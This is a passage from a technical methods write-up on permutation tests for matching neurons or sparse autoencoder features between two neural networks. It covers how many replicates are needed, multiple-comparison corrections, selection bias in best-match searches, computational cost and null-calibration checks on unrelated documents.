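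This measure gives a score of 0.5 to two unrelated features that are each 1 on half of all tokens and 0 on the rest. For a pair chosen in advance, the p-value is the same as with the Pearson correlation, because reordering changes only the sum of products in the numerator. But the raw scores are not comparable. In a search, this measure also gives higher scores to candidates that are active often, so it may select a different partner than the Pearson correlation would.

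### How many replicates

Gröger and colleagues found that 200 to 500 replicates were enough for stable thresholds and p-values. Testing thousands of units separately can require far more. A Bonferroni correction for 16,384 units requires p-values below about $3 \times 10^{-6}$, which takes at least 327,679 replicates.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs far fewer replicates. It limits the expected share of false matches among those reported, rather than the chance of reporting any false match. If 1,000 of the 16,384 units have real matches that beat every replicate, 327 replicates are enough to limit this expected share to 5 percent. The guarantee requires the p-values to be independent or positively dependent, and p-values from units run on the same text may not meet this condition.

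Researchers can also compare each unit's score with the highest best-match score of any unit in each replicate. This limits the chance of even one false match, and a few hundred replicates are enough. But one rare feature with a chance correlation near 1 can raise the threshold for every other unit. Researchers can reduce this problem by setting separate thresholds for rare and common units, as long as they divide the error rate between the groups.

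### Why the whole search has to run again

Finding the best match once and then reordering only that pair compares the best of thousands of correlations with replicates that each contain just one. Suppose a unit has 16,384 independent candidates and is unrelated to all of them. Its best match is typically about four standard deviations above zero, while the replicates for the chosen pair are centred on zero. The probability that the best match falls below even the 99.9th percentile of the replicates is less than one in 10 million, so practically every unrelated unit would pass. Near-duplicates reduce the effective number of candidates, but even with 100 independent candidates, more than 99 percent of unrelated units would pass at the 5 percent level.

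This happens with any null, including document exchange, because the error is in how the researcher chose the pair. Testing a single pair is valid if the researcher chooses the partner on one set of documents and runs the test on another, independent set. Suvorikova and colleagues split their documents this way in a related problem, using half to select the features that contribute most to a difference between topics and the other half to estimate those contributions.

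A different control gives each feature another feature's partner. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) does this with SAEs trained on image models, using a test based on the models' outputs. In three settings, 54, 230 and 356 of 512 matched pairs pass the test, while none of 4,608 re-paired ones do. The paper describes the second result as the pass rate of a random matching within the trained SAEs. This control shows that the choice of partner matters, but it doesn't measure how well the best of thousands of candidates would do in an unrelated SAE.

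### What it costs

Comparing 16,384 features with 16,384 others on 1 million tokens takes one multiplication and one addition per pair and token:

$$2 \times 16{,}384^2 \times 10^6 \approx 5.4 \times 10^{14}$$

A processor that performs $10^{14}$ operations per second would need about 5 seconds per replicate. At that rate, 500 replicates would take 45 minutes, but the 327,679 that a Bonferroni correction requires would take about 20 days. Two copies of GPT-2 medium have 36 times as many pairs, so each replicate would take about three minutes.

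SAE features require much less arithmetic because most of the products are zero. In the SAEs of Luo and colleagues, about 20 of the 16,384 features are active on each token, so only about $20 \times 20 = 400$ products per token are non-zero, or $4 \times 10^8$ for 1 million tokens. Finding the maxima also requires checking $2.7 \times 10^8$ correlations. The total is several hundred thousand times less arithmetic than the dense calculation, although scattered memory access makes the actual speedup smaller.

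Reordering doesn't change a unit's mean or standard deviation, so these need computing only once. Replicates are independent and can run in parallel. Studying only 1,000 units of the first network cuts the dense computation by a factor of 16. The search must still include every candidate in the second network, because dropping those that matched poorly would bring back the selection problem. Choosing partners on separate documents reduces computation further, since each replicate then needs one correlation per unit instead of 16,384.

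### A check on unrelated documents

Researchers can test the whole procedure on data where the right answer is known. They split the documents at random into two halves, take the first network's activations on one half and the second network's on the other, and pair the documents in order. Because the split is random, the paired documents have unrelated content. Running steps 3 to 7 on these data should give p-values of 0.05 or less for at most about 5 percent of units, averaged over many splits.

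A token shuffle will usually fail this check unless the units have almost no autocorrelation. The check also reveals shared responses to position. For example, units that fire on the first token still correlate perfectly on unrelated documents, so they will count as matches under a circular shift but not under document exchange.

The artificial pairs need the same structure as the real data. If the documents are chunks of books, splitting them at random breaks up the books and makes document exchange seem valid when it isn't. Pairing whole books, chunk by chunk, exposes the problem. Checking exchange within a source requires pairing code with code and prose with prose. The check doesn't work for same-token permutation, because the two networks no longer read the same token on each row.

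One split is not enough, because all the units in it depend on the same documents. When Liang and colleagues tested shifts on share prices, they drew 10,000 pairs of unrelated periods and examined the whole distribution of p-values, not only those below 0.05. Examining the whole distribution is worth copying because a search depends on very small p-values. They also ran the test on matching periods to see whether it detected real relationships. It did for prices, returns and volatility, but the result for prices meant little because the test also found relationships between unrelated periods.

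Rare units need a separate check. Suvorikova and colleagues built confidence intervals by resampling whole documents. On simulated data, their 95 percent intervals contained the true value 94.5 to 95.5 percent of the time, but coverage fell well below 95 percent when a few rare documents had a large influence on the estimates. A null can have the same weakness, so it helps to group units by how many documents they are active in and calculate each group's rejection rate. The average rate could be 5 percent even if the rate were 2 percent for rare features and 8 percent for topic features.
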